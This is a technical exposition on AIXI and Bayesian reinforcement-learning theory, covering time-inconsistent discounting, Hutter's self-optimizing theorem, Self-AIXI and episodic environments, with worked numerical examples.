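Hyperbolic weights are an example of a sliding discount, in which the weight of a reward depends only on its distance from the present. Only the geometric sliding discount is time consistent, a result that Lattimore and Hutter trace to the economist Robert Strotz. It follows from their theorem. Let $g(n)$ be the weight of a reward $n$ steps away. The reward of step $t$ has weight $g(t-1)$ at step 1 and $g(t-2)$ at step 2. Consistency requires $g(t-2)$ to be a fixed multiple of $g(t-1)$ for every $t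 \ge 2$, so each value of $g$ is the same fraction of the one before.

This restriction does not apply to a power function, because its weights depend on the absolute time step and not on the distance from the present. The reward of step 100 has the weight $100^{-2}$ whether the agent is at step 1 or at step 99. A fixed lifetime is time consistent for the same reason, but a window that always covers the next $h$ steps is not. Changing a geometric discount factor over time is also inconsistent, even though each factor would be consistent if the agent kept it forever. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as an artefact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

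These results concern the discount function, not the environment class, so they hold for AIXI, for a Bayes agent with a small class, and even for an agent that knows its environment.

### Plans that the agent never carries out

Lattimore and Hutter show how much reward an inconsistent agent can lose. In their example, the agent can collect only one reward, worth $t/(t+1)$, at a step $t$ of its choice. An agent that always plans two steps ahead compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it continues this way forever without collecting anything. An agent that discounts geometrically with a factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at step 3, because from then on the reward grows more slowly than the discount reduces it.

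Extending the window to infinity does not help. An undiscounted agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps collects the reward at step $m$, so it waits longer as its lifetime grows, and in the limit it waits forever. Hutter describes immortal agents as lazy when discussing a nearly identical example.

A window that grows with the agent's age can also fail, as this constructed example shows. Waiting gives a reward of 0. The agent may harvest once, at any step $j$, and then receives $1 - 1/j$ at step $j$ and every later step. Harvesting at step 2 yields 1/2 per step forever, and harvesting at step 100 yields 0.99. The agent knows all this, so it has nothing to learn.

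Suppose that the agent's current weights are $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\ldots$ and it considers postponing the harvest from step $j$ to step $j+1$. It would lose the payment at step $j$, which is worth $\gamma_j(1-1/j)$. Every later payment would rise by $1/j - 1/(j+1) = 1/(j(j+1))$, which is worth $\Gamma_{j+1}/(j(j+1))$ in total. Postponing is better exactly when

$$\frac{\Gamma_{j+1}}{\gamma_j} > j^2 - 1.$$

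An agent that at step $k$ plans up to step $4k^2$, with equal weights, has $\Gamma_{j+1}/\gamma_j = 4k^2 - j$. Postponing is better up to $j = 2k-1$ and worse from $j = 2k$ on, so the agent plans to harvest at step $2k$. At step 10, it plans up to step 400. Harvesting immediately would bring 391 payments of 0.9, or about 352, while harvesting at step 20 would bring 381 payments of 0.95, or about 362, so it waits. At step 20, it plans up to step 1,600 and prefers to harvest at step 40. Because the planned harvest is always at twice the current step, the agent never harvests and its total reward is 0. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 400 steps would make the same plan at step 10 and carry it out at step 20.

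Replanning with a new geometric factor can fail in the same way. With a factor $\gamma$, the ratio $\Gamma_{j+1}/\gamma_j$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for every $j$. The table shows the result for two choices of the factor, the equal weights and the fixed function $t^{-2}$.

| Weights used at step $k$ | Ratio $\Gamma_{j+1}/\gamma_j$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Equal up to step $4k^2$ | $4k^2 - j$ | always plans to harvest at step $2k$, never does |
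| Geometric with factor $1 - 1/(4k^2)$ | $4k^2 - 1$ | always plans to harvest at step $2k$, never does |
| Geometric with factor $1 - 1/k$ | $k - 1$ | harvests at once |
| Fixed function $t^{-2}$ | about $j$ | harvests at step 2 |

At step 1, the factor $1-1/k$ is 0 and the agent is indifferent between harvesting and waiting, since harvesting then yields no reward. If it waits, it harvests at step 2. Both changing factors violate the condition for time consistency, but only the faster-growing one ruins the agent's performance here. A window that always covers the next 100 steps is also inconsistent, but an agent that uses it still harvests at step 10 or 11, so inconsistent weights need not do harm in every environment.

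With weights of $t^{-2}$, the agent carries out its plan but earns only 1/2 per step, when waiting longer would have earned it almost 1. With weights of $t^{-1.1}$, it would wait until step 11 and then earn 10/11 per step. Both agents act optimally by their own discount functions at every step. The agent that plans up to step $4k^2$ fails by its own standards, because it always plans to collect most of the reward it could possibly receive and ends up with none.

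Hutter warns that an agent with a moving horizon such as $m_k = k^2$ can perform very poorly. In the harvesting example, this horizon happens to do no harm because the agent harvests by step 2. But it fails if the payments change slightly, so that a harvest at step $j$ pays $1 - 4/j$ per step if $j$ is greater than 4, and nothing otherwise. At step $k$, the best time to harvest is again about $2k$, and an agent still waiting at step 3 will wait forever.

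The harvesting environment is computable, so it belongs to AIXI's environment class, but it is not an ergodic MDP because the agent cannot undo a harvest. The failure of a moving horizon here is therefore a reason not to use one for AIXI, but it is not evidence that a moving horizon does badly in ergodic MDPs.

### Limiting the damage

Small inconsistencies in the discount weights do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance between the weights used at two steps by summing their absolute differences over all future rewards. They bound the value that the agent loses, judged by its weights at step 1, by a sum of such distances over the part of its life that matters to it at step 1. Rounding errors in a geometric discount function therefore cannot cause serious trouble, and neither can cutting off the planning at a fixed depth, as long as that depth is great enough. In the harvesting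 example the bound does not limit the loss, because the agent's window grows by $8k+4$ steps between step $k$ and step $k+1$ and the sum of the distances grows without limit.

Programs for games such as chess routinely search to a fixed depth, so their horizon is a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter observe that this seems to cause serious inconsistency only rarely in practice, presumably because few games offer rewards that keep improving with delay.

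An agent that knows how its weights will change can also plan for this. Lattimore and Hutter treat its future selves as the other players in a game, where each player controls one step and has its own weights. They prove that such a game always has a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no single self gains by departing. In the harvesting example, the self at step $k$ knows that its successors may not keep to its plan of harvesting at step $2k$. It waits if one of them will harvest by step $4k$, and otherwise it harvests immediately. In every equilibrium some self harvests within the first few steps. But there can be several equilibria with different rewards. In the single-reward example, the agent may collect at odd steps or at even steps. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as one more reason to use time-consistent weights from the start.

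### Experiments with different discount functions

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, tested some of these predictions in simulation. They extended AIXIjs, Aslanides and colleagues' software for experiments with AIXI and related agents, to accept arbitrary discount functions. They gave the agent an exact model of its environment, which isolates the effect of discounting from that of learning. The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling many possible futures up to a fixed depth.

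The environment is a deterministic MDP in which the agent can take an immediate reward of 4 at any step, or take a different action for six steps and receive 1,000. A far-sighted agent that repeats the longer route earns well over 100 per step on average. The experiments compared geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting, but the paper omits the geometric results because they offered little insight.

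For hyperbolic discounting, Lamont and colleagues varied $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 3.0 in increments of 0.2. The search looked 10 steps ahead and drew 10,000 samples. The agent went for the large reward when $\kappa$ was below 1.8 and took the small one otherwise. At exactly 1.8 it procrastinated, planning at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one.

The power discounting experiment used $\beta = 1.01$, a search depth of 7 and 100,000 samples. The agent took the small reward at first but later switched to the large one and stayed with it, so its average reward over the 200 steps shown lay between those of the two kinds of hyperbolic agent. No time inconsistency was detected.

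These results agree qualitatively with the theory, in that hyperbolic weights can produce endless delay and power weights make an agent more far-sighted with age. However, discounting alone does not account for the agent's short-sighted behaviour. With $\kappa = 1.8$, a reward of 1,000 six steps away is worth $1000/(1 + 1.8\times 6)$, or about 85, while ten immediate rewards of 4 are together worth only about 9. An exact planner would choose the large reward at this $\kappa$ and at every other value that Lamont and colleagues tried. It would also do so under the power function, even at step 1, where the large reward is worth about 140 and seven small ones together about 10. The search must therefore have contributed to the short-sighted behaviour. Lamont and colleagues say that the agent behaved as predicted only with appropriate search parameters.

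The search depth also limits what the power experiment can show about growing horizons. With $\beta = 1.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the effective horizon is about $20^{100}$ times the agent's age, so it is enormous from the beginning. The first seven steps carry less than 3% of the total weight. Because the search covers only seven steps, the agent's age affects it through the relative weights of rewards within those steps. At step 1, a reward six steps away has about 14% of the weight of an immediate one, and at step 100 it has about 94%.

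## The self-optimizing theorem

With two levers, one can calculate when a Bayes agent will test the uncertain one. In a large environment class this calculation is infeasible, because the agent's plan depends on everything it might learn from every possible series of actions. A theorem Hutter proved in 2002 lets one avoid the calculation by studying a simpler policy instead. If some sequence of policies is self-optimizing for an environment class, the Bayes agent for that class is too, for any prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight.

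The Bayes agent can be self-optimizing for a class of environments only if some policy is, because the agent's own policy would be one. Hutter showed that the existence of such a policy is also sufficient, without any further assumption about the class. This policy need not be Bayesian or efficient. It might act at random for a while, estimate how the environment works, and then act on its estimates.

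### The average-reward version

For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, let

$$L^\pi_\nu = m\left(\bar V^*_{\nu,m} - \bar V^\pi_{\nu,m}\right)$$

be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to lose in environment $\nu$, compared with the best policy for $\nu$. Write $\tilde\pi_m$ for the rival and $\pi_{\xi,m}$ for the Bayes agent with this lifetime. The theorem has two parts:

1. If the rival loses at most $\Delta(m)$ in every environment of the class, the Bayes agent loses at most $\Delta(m)/w(\mu)$ in the true environment $\mu$.
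2. If the rival's average loss per step goes to zero in every environment as $m$ grows, so does the Bayes agent's.

The proof starts from the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. The total reward that $\pi$ can expect under the mixture is therefore

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,m\bar V^*_{\nu,m} \;-\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,L^\pi_\nu.$$

Only the subtracted sum depends on the policy. The Bayes agent maximises the whole expression, so of all policies it has the smallest weighted loss. Since no loss is negative, dropping every environment except $\mu$ from its weighted loss cannot increase the sum. Together these two facts give

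$$w(\mu)\,L^{\pi_{\xi,m}}_\mu \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,L^{\pi_{\xi,m}}_\nu \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,L^{\tilde\pi_m}_\nu.$$

Dividing by $w(\mu)$ bounds the Bayes agent's loss in the true environment $\mu$ by the rival's weighted loss divided by $w(\mu)$. If the rival loses at most $\Delta(m)$ in every environment, its weighted loss is also at most $\Delta(m)$, which proves the first part.

### A worked bound

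Take a class of three environments, A, B and C, and a lifetime of 1,000 steps. The rival spends some of this time exploring and loses 30 units of reward in A, 30 in B and 60 in C.

| Environment | Weight | Rival's loss | Weight × loss | Bound on the Bayes agent's loss | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 72 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 120 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 180 | 0.18 |

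The rival's weighted loss is 15 + 9 + 12 = 36. If C is the true environment, the Bayes agent loses at most 36/0.2 = 180, or 0.18 per step, which is three times the rival's loss in C. The theorem only bounds the Bayes agent's loss by a fixed multiple of the rival's weighted loss, so it allows the Bayes agent to do worse than the rival in some environments.

To see where the 180 comes from, suppose a policy never explores, and that it loses nothing in A and B but loses $x$ in C, where exploring would have earned more reward. Its weighted loss is $0.2x$. The Bayes agent can prefer this policy to the rival only if $0.2x$ is at most 36, so $x$ is at most 180. If $x$ were larger, the agent would do better under the mixture by copying the rival.

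The Bayes agent cannot reach all three bounds at once. Losses of 72, 120 and 180 would give a weighted loss of 108, but the limit is 36. It can lose 180 in C only if it loses nothing in A and B.

### A true environment with a tiny weight

The factor $1/w(\mu)$ can be enormous. If a finite class takes its weights from the simplicity prior and the shortest program for the true environment is 50 bits long, then $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-50}$. If the rival's weighted loss is again 36, the bound is $36\times 2^{50}$, or about $4\times10^{16}$. This bound is uninformative for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, because the agent cannot lose more than 1,000.

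The bound per step eventually shrinks as the lifetime $m$ grows. If the rival's weighted loss stays at 36 for every $m$, the bound falls below 1 per step once $m$ exceeds $4\times10^{16}$, which takes about 1,300 years at a million steps per second. If the rival's loss instead grows like $m^{2/3}$, the rate that Hutter obtains for ergodic MDPs, the bound per step is about $2^{50}m^{-1/3}$ and falls below 1 only once $m$ exceeds $2^{150}$, or about $10^{45}$.

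These figures are upper limits on the loss, not predictions of it. Suppose every observation is a 1 in the true environment and the result of a fair coin toss in all the others, whatever the agent does. Each observation then doubles the odds in favour of the true environment. After 50 steps its posterior weight is about one half, and after 60 steps it is 0.999. If the agent can still choose freely among its levers at that point, it will have lost about 60 units of reward, far less than $4\times10^{16}$. The bound ignores how fast evidence accumulates, so it must also cover environments in which the agent learns nothing unless it gives up reward to get information.

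### Why the weighted losses vanish

The second part of the theorem needs one more step when the class is infinite. The rival's average loss goes to zero in each environment, but possibly at different speeds, so there may be no lifetime at which it is small in all of them. Hutter's lemma shows that the weighted average of these losses across environments still goes to zero.

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite set of environments has a total weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The remaining environments contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the weighted average, because the average loss per step never exceeds 1. In each environment in the set, the rival's average loss is below $\varepsilon$ for all sufficiently long lifetimes. Because the set is finite, one threshold lifetime works for all of them, and beyond it they contribute at most another $\varepsilon$ together. The weighted average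 is then at most $2\varepsilon$, so it tends to 0 as the lifetime grows.

The lemma gives no rate of convergence. For example, let environment number $k$ have weight $2^{-k}$, and let the rival lose 1 per step there if the lifetime is below $10^k$ and nothing otherwise. At a lifetime of a million steps, the rival's weighted average loss is 1/64 per step. Environment 1 has weight 1/2, so the bound on the Bayes agent's loss there is 1/32 per step, even though the rival loses nothing in environment 1 at any lifetime of 10 or more. If the thresholds grew faster than $10^k$, the bound would shrink even more slowly. Hutter therefore gives a rate for the Bayes agent in ergodic MDPs only when the class is finite.

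### A different policy for each lifetime

Each inequality so far compares two policies with the same lifetime $m$, and nothing connects the Bayes agents for different lifetimes.

An example with two environments, Poor and Rich, shows how the Bayes agent's lifetime of $m$ steps affects whether it explores. The left lever always gives 0.7 in both. The right lever always gives 0.5 in Poor, which has weight 0.8, and 0.9 in Rich, which has weight 0.2. A policy that pulls right once and then keeps to the better lever loses 0.2 in Poor and nothing in Rich, so its weighted loss is 0.16. A policy that never pulls right loses nothing in Poor and $0.2m$ in Rich, so its weighted loss is $0.04m$. The Bayes agent therefore never pulls right if its lifetime is 3 steps, but does so at once if its lifetime is 100 steps. If Rich is the true environment, the agent with the short lifetime loses 0.2 at every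 step.

The theorem says that the average loss can be made as small as one likes by choosing a long enough lifetime in advance.

In the average-reward version, every comparison begins at step 1, with the prior weights and an empty history, and each policy then produces its own history. So it is enough that the rival policy does well when it chooses every action itself.

### The discounted version

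To follow one agent through time, Hutter replaces the lifetime with a discount function. He then compares the agent at every step $t$, after the history $h_{<t}$, with a rival policy $\tilde\pi_t$ that could take over at that step.

Leike states the theorem as follows. Let $\pi$ be the policy that has produced the history in the true environment $\mu$. Suppose that, with probability one on such histories,

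$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^{\tilde\pi_t}_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{for every } \nu \text{ in the class.}$$

Then, with probability one on the same histories,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0,$$

where $\pi_\xi$ is the Bayes agent. If $\pi$ is the Bayes agent itself and the premise holds whichever environment in the class is the true one, the Bayes agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.

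The rivals need not be consistent with one another. The rival for step 100 may plan to explore for ten steps, and the rival for step 101 may start exploring from scratch, so no single agent could follow both plans. The rivals may even act at random. Hutter regards it as a strength of the theorem that such a sequence is enough to guarantee the success of one consistent, deterministic policy.

The loss bound carries over with posterior weights in place of prior weights. With all values taken after the history $h_{<t}$,

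$$w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\left(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\right) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\left(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi_t}_\nu\right).$$

This step relies on the Bayes agent's policy being optimal in the mixture from every history onwards, not just from the first step. A fixed discount function ensures this. An agent that replans with a moving horizon may never carry out its plans, so the inequality can fail for it.

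The gap in $\mu$ is then at most the weighted sum on the right divided by $w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$, which now changes with the history. If this posterior weight of the true environment could shrink to zero, the bound might not shrink.

### Why the true environment keeps its weight

Bad luck can reduce the posterior weight of the true environment. In the example with Fair and Generous, Generous starts with a weight of 0.2, and a single failure of the right lever reduces this to about 0.05 even if Generous is the true environment. To show that such setbacks cannot add up to a complete loss of weight, Hutter considers the ratio

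$$z_t = \frac{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\mu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})} = \frac{w(\mu)}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}.$$

It starts at 1 and rises when the true environment loses weight. The next percept $e$ multiplies it by $\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)/\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Averaging this factor over the percepts that $\mu$ can produce gives

$$\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)} = \sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t) \le 1.$$

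So the ratio never rises in expectation, whichever action the agent takes.

We can check this with Generous, whose inverse weight starts at 5. If the right lever pays, which happens with probability 0.9, the inverse falls to about 3.22. If the lever fails, it rises to 21. The expected inverse is 0.9 × 3.22 + 0.1 × 21, which is 5 again.

A non-negative quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale, and by a theorem of Joseph Doob it converges to a finite limit with probability one. Since $z_t$ stays finite, the posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number. The argument works for any policy and any class, including AIXI's. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* states the same property and adds that an environment that is incompatible with the true one, in a probabilistic sense, loses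 all its weight.

Because $z_t$ is a supermartingale, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If Generous is the true environment, the probability that its weight ever drops to 0.002, a hundredth of its prior weight, is therefore at most 1%. For finite classes, Hutter shows that if the rivals' gaps shrink at some rate, then with probability $1-\varepsilon$ the Bayes agent's gap shrinks at the same rate, up to a constant factor of order $1/\varepsilon$.

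The remaining step is to show that the weighted sum of the rivals' gaps goes to zero. Hutter uses his lemma on weighted averages, but he proves it only for fixed weights, and posterior weights change at every step. This makes no difference in a finite class because no weight exceeds 1. In an infinite class, the weight might conceivably keep moving to environments where the rivals' gaps are still large.

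The supermartingale argument rules this out too. Let $q$ be the total prior weight of all environments outside some large finite set. Their combined weighted probability of the percepts so far, divided by the probability under $\mu$, starts at $q$ and never rises in expectation, so the probability that this ratio ever reaches $\sqrt q$ is at most $\sqrt q$. The posterior weight of these environments is at most the ratio divided by $w(\mu)$. Enlarging the finite set makes $q$ arbitrarily small, so the environments outside it keep a negligible share of the weight at all times, and the proof of the lemma still holds.

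### The rival must succeed in every environment

The theorem requires a single sequence of policies that succeeds in every environment in the class, without prior knowledge of which one is the true one. This is much stronger than requiring a good policy for each environment separately, since each environment has its own optimal policy.

The guarantee can fail in every environment if the rival does badly in just one. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the rival loses 0.5 per step in B, however long its lifetime. Its weighted loss is then at least 0.15 per step, so the bound for C is at least 0.75 per step, even if the rival does perfectly in C.

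For some classes, no sequence of policies meets the premise of the average-reward version. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, with no way back. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0. The good door is on the left in one environment and on the right in another. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ loses about $1-p$ per step in the first environment and $p$ in the second, so it fails in at least one of them. AIXI's class contains both environments, so it does not meet the premise. The premise holds mainly for classes in which an agent can repair its mistakes.

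The proof of the discounted version needs a slightly weaker assumption than the theorem states. It multiplies the rival's gap in each environment by the posterior weight, so the proof still holds if the rival fails in $\nu$, provided the evidence rules $\nu$ out. But the evidence depends on the agent's actions. If two environments differ only in the results of an action the agent avoids, their relative weights never change.

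### The histories on which the rival must succeed

The confusion over histories that Leike describes concerns the premise of the discounted version. The rival must approach the optimal value on the history that $\pi$ has produced, though it is natural to assume, wrongly, that doing so on its own history is enough.

If $\pi$ and all the rivals are the same exploring policy, the theorem implies only that the Bayes agent would do well if it took over from that policy. To conclude that it does well on its own history, one must show that the rivals succeed on the histories the Bayes agent produces in the true environment.

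The levers in Poor and Rich show what can happen when the premise fails. The rival that pulls right once and then keeps pulling the better lever is strongly asymptotically optimal when it acts alone. But a Bayes agent that cares almost only about the next reward pulls left forever, so its history never includes a pull of the right lever. A rival that takes over from it has to test that lever, and in Poor it loses almost 0.2 by doing so, however late it takes over. The premise therefore fails. The conclusion fails too, because the Bayes agent loses 0.2 at every step in Rich.

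With the weights $t^{-2}$, the same rival meets the theorem's premise. The next reward carries less than $1/t$ of the remaining weight, so a test at step $t$ lowers the value by less than $0.2/t$ in Poor and not at all in Rich, whatever the history. The theorem then implies that the Bayes agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, so it must eventually try the right lever.

If the agent postpones the test from step $j$ to step $j+1$, it gains $0.8\times0.2\,(\gamma_j-\gamma_{j+1})$ because a later test loses less discounted reward in Poor, and it loses $0.2\times0.2\,\gamma_j$ because it misses a better reward in Rich. Postponing is better as long as $\gamma_{j+1}/\gamma_j$ is less than 0.75, which holds up to $j=6$, so the agent first pulls the right lever at step 7.

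Hutter's statement of the theorem is less explicit about the histories than Leike's, but his paper notes that the conclusion holds for whichever past actions satisfy the premise. He adds that one usually has to prove the premise for all possible past actions, because the Bayes agent's actions are hard to characterise. Lattimore later gave a version that is explicit about the histories but, according to Leike, less general.

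Hutter also lets the past percepts in the premise come from $\nu$, while Leike takes them from the true environment $\mu$. This difference does not affect the result as long as the same policy chooses the past actions. On histories from $\mu$ where $\nu$ keeps a positive share of the weight, anything that has probability one under $\nu$ also has probability one under $\mu$, so the rival's gap in $\nu$ goes to zero there. On the other histories, the weight of $\nu$ goes to zero, so its gap has no effect in the limit.

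The theorem is easy to misread. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) reproduces Leike's formulation correctly, but introduces it by saying that if some policy or sequence of policies achieves strong asymptotic optimality in a class, then AIXI can achieve it too. Taken literally, this is false, because strong asymptotic optimality concerns a policy's own history. The paper also mentions an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal in general environments, where AIXI is not.

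Adding exploration to the rival policy is not enough to satisfy the premise either. Leike considers a policy that chooses actions for the information they provide until step $t$ and then switches to the Bayes agent. This shows only that the Bayes agent does well after another policy has explored enough. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent built this way would have to switch when the Bayes agent's value is close enough to the optimum, and an agent that does not know the true environment cannot tell when that is.

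### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues prove a similar theorem for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all of them. Besides the mixture $\xi$ over environments, it has a mixture $\zeta$ over a class of policies, whose weights it updates by Bayes' rule as it observes its own actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that it will act as $\zeta$ predicts from the next step on.

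Self-AIXI inherits the self-optimizing property under an additional condition. All the rivals must belong to the policy class, and after every history the mixture policy must be nearly as good as the rival:

$$V^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t}) \ge V^{\tilde\pi_t}_\xi(h_{<t}) - \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \to 0.$$

The proof is almost the same as for the Bayes agent. Self-AIXI improves on $\zeta$'s choice of action at every step, so its value in the mixture of environments is at least $\zeta$'s. By the condition, $\zeta$'s value is at least the rival's minus $\varepsilon_t$. The weighted sum in the loss bound therefore grows by at most $\varepsilon_t$, which tends to zero.

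The condition is demanding because it applies to every history, including histories of poor actions, from which Self-AIXI would learn to expect more poor actions of itself. Catt and colleagues say they have not found any interesting classes of environments and policies that satisfy all the assumptions. They also use geometric discounting, and note that there may be no widely recognised environment classes with self-optimizing policies under it.

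They prove separately that Self-AIXI's value in the mixture approaches AIXI's in expectation. The proof requires the agent's own policy to belong to its policy class, and they leave open which non-trivial classes contain it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a policy class that contains the agents' own optimal policies for a different kind of agent, Bayesian players in a repeated game who are uncertain about one another's strategies. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device.

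Catt and colleagues' convergence proof also assumes that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its expected shortfall must not be much larger after the worst available action than after the action it takes. Kim and Lee consider this assumption ad hoc and avoid it by making the agent take random actions at a small fixed rate. They prove that the agent then comes within a chosen margin of the optimal value on its own history.

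Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five small environments, with one run of 10,000 steps in each. The self-predicting version received more reward in three of them, for example 1.08 per step against −1.0 in a maze, and about the same in the other two. Both programs took random actions with a probability that started at 20% and decreased over time. The experiment therefore compares how quickly the two approximations learn when part of their exploration comes from random actions instead of Bayesian planning. It does not test whether Self-AIXI meets the theorem's condition.

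## Episodic, ergodic and other environments in which mistakes can be repaired

In the "heaven and hell" problem, an agent must choose between two options and cannot undo its choice. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives a version with two environments. In each, the first action determines whether every reward is 1 or every reward is 0, but the right action differs between the two. No policy does well in both, however long the agent lives, so no policy is self-optimizing for average reward.

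The discounted definition ignores past losses, so every policy satisfies it from step 2 on. This loophole closes if the agent can wait in front of the doors for as long as it likes, with a reward of 0 per step. While it waits, the optimal value remains 1 in both environments, and the history contains no information about the doors. Whichever door the agent eventually takes is the wrong one in one of the two environments, so its policy's values in the two environments add up to at most 1, and their gaps from the optimal value add up to at least 1. This holds after any period of waiting and under any discount function, so no policy is self-optimizing for the modified pair.

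A Bayes agent can have a guarantee only if its class of environments excludes such pairs, and AIXI's class includes them. The simplest way to exclude them is to let the agent start again.

### What a reset provides

An episodic environment returns to the same starting condition after each trial. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a slightly more general case, the factorizable environment. If episode $r$ runs from step $n_r+1$ to step $n_{r+1}$, the probability of all percepts in $s$ episodes is a product with one factor for each episode:

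$$\mu(e_{1:n_s}\,\|\,a_{1:n_s}) = \prod_{r=0}^{s-1}\mu_r(e_{n_r+1:n_{r+1}}\,\|\,a_{n_r+1:n_{r+1}}).$$

Each factor depends only on the actions and percepts of its own episode. In an episodic environment, all the factors are also the same. If the factors could differ, the agent may have nothing to learn from experience, since the good door could be on a different side in every episode.

An agent that knows a factorizable environment can ignore both earlier and later episodes when it chooses an action, so every horizon that reaches the end of the current episode leads to the same actions. In a series of chess games with a reward only for winning, a horizon of one move is useless, but any horizon longer than a game is long enough.

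This does not carry over to a Bayes agent. A mixture of several episodic environments does not factorize, because the result of one game changes the agent's weights for the next. An agent that looks ahead only to the end of the current game has no reason to risk losing it to gain information, even if that information would help it win the next thousand games.

Because of the reset, a single mistake can lose the agent at most $\ell$ units of reward, where $\ell$ is the number of steps in an episode. The reset also makes repeated trials of a plan comparable, where a plan is a rule that fixes the agent's action for every series of percepts within an episode. Each repetition gives an independent sample from the same distribution of returns, so the average return approaches the plan's expected return.

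An episode of fixed length allows only finitely many plans, so an agent with a long enough lifetime can try each plan many times in a small fraction of its episodes and then keep to the one with the best average reward. These policies, one for each lifetime, are self-optimizing for average reward in any class of episodic environments with the same episode length. The self-optimizing theorem then implies that the Bayes agent for such a class is self-optimizing too.

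This method is impractical. Even with two actions, two percepts and ten steps, the agent has to choose in 1,023 different situations, so there are $2^{1023}$ plans.

### From episodes to a Markov decision process

Most of an episode's history is usually irrelevant to the next percept. If that percept depends only on the present situation, the action and the position within the episode, then the situation and position together can serve as the state. The last position leads back to the first, so the endless series of episodes forms a single MDP. If no shorter description is enough, the whole history of the current episode can serve as the state, since an episode of bounded length has only finitely many histories.

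This MDP is ergodic if it has finitely many states, the agent can observe them, and every episode ends. To see why, consider a policy that chooses all its actions at random. If any policy can reach a given state within an episode, the random policy reaches it with some fixed positive probability in every episode. The episodes are independent, so with probability one it reaches the state in infinitely many of them. (States that no policy can reach play no role, and one can delete them.)

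### A ten-step task with a fatal move

Suppose a robot works in episodes of ten steps. Walking always gives a reward of 0.6. The robot can also jump, and the agent's class contains two environments that differ in what a jump does. In Sturdy, a jump gives a reward of 1. In Fragile, a jump breaks the robot, which receives 0 for that step and the rest of the episode. After step 10, a technician repairs the robot and puts it back at the start.

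Fragile is an ergodic MDP with 19 states. The robot can be intact at any of the ten positions and broken at any except the first. If the technician never came, a broken robot would stay broken and the MDP would contain a trap.

Let the prior weights be 0.2 for Sturdy and 0.8 for Fragile, and let the agent try its first jump at step $j$ of the first episode. In Sturdy it loses 0.4 at each of the $j-1$ steps before the jump. In Fragile it loses 0.6 at each of the $11-j$ steps from the jump to the repair. The weighted loss is

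$$0.2\times0.4\,(j-1) + 0.8\times0.6\,(11-j) = 5.2-0.4j.$$

The best time for the test is step 10, because the technician is then about to arrive if the robot breaks. Testing at that step has a weighted loss of 1.2, while never jumping has a weighted loss of 0.8 per episode. A Bayes agent with a one-episode lifetime therefore never jumps, but one with a lifetime of two or more episodes jumps at the end of the first.

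Without the technician, an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps has a weighted loss of $0.48m$ if it jumps at once and $0.08m$ if it never jumps. Jumping later is also worse than never jumping.

| Lifetime of $m \ge 20$ steps | With the technician | Without the technician |
|---|---|---|
| First jump | step 10 | never |
| Total loss in Sturdy | 3.6 | $0.4m$ |
| Total loss in Fragile | 0.6 | 0 |

With the technician, the loss per step goes to zero in both environments as the lifetime grows. Without the technician, the agent loses 0.4 per step in Sturdy however long it lives. A different prior only changes which environment the agent fails in. If Sturdy has a weight above 0.6, the agent jumps at once and loses 0.6 per step in Fragile.

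### A reset that is only apparent

All this depends on the factorization. If something carries over from one episode to the next, episodes may start differently even when their starts look the same to the agent.

Suppose that the true environment is a third one, Worn. The first 100 jumps each give a reward of 1 but weaken the robot's frame, which the technician does not inspect. The next jump breaks the robot for good, and it earns nothing in any later episode. An agent that considers only Sturdy and Fragile jumps at step 10, receives a 1, rules out Fragile and jumps at every step after that. At step 110 it makes its 101st jump and receives a 0. Its mixture gave this percept a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule no longer defines posterior weights. This does not contradict the self-optimizing theorem, because Worn was not in the agent's class of environments.

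Adding Worn to the class does not solve the problem. After 100 successful jumps, Sturdy and Worn have produced the same percepts, and the agent faces the heaven-and-hell problem again. It loses 0.6 reward per step forever if it jumps once more in Worn, and 0.4 per step forever if it gives up jumping in Sturdy.

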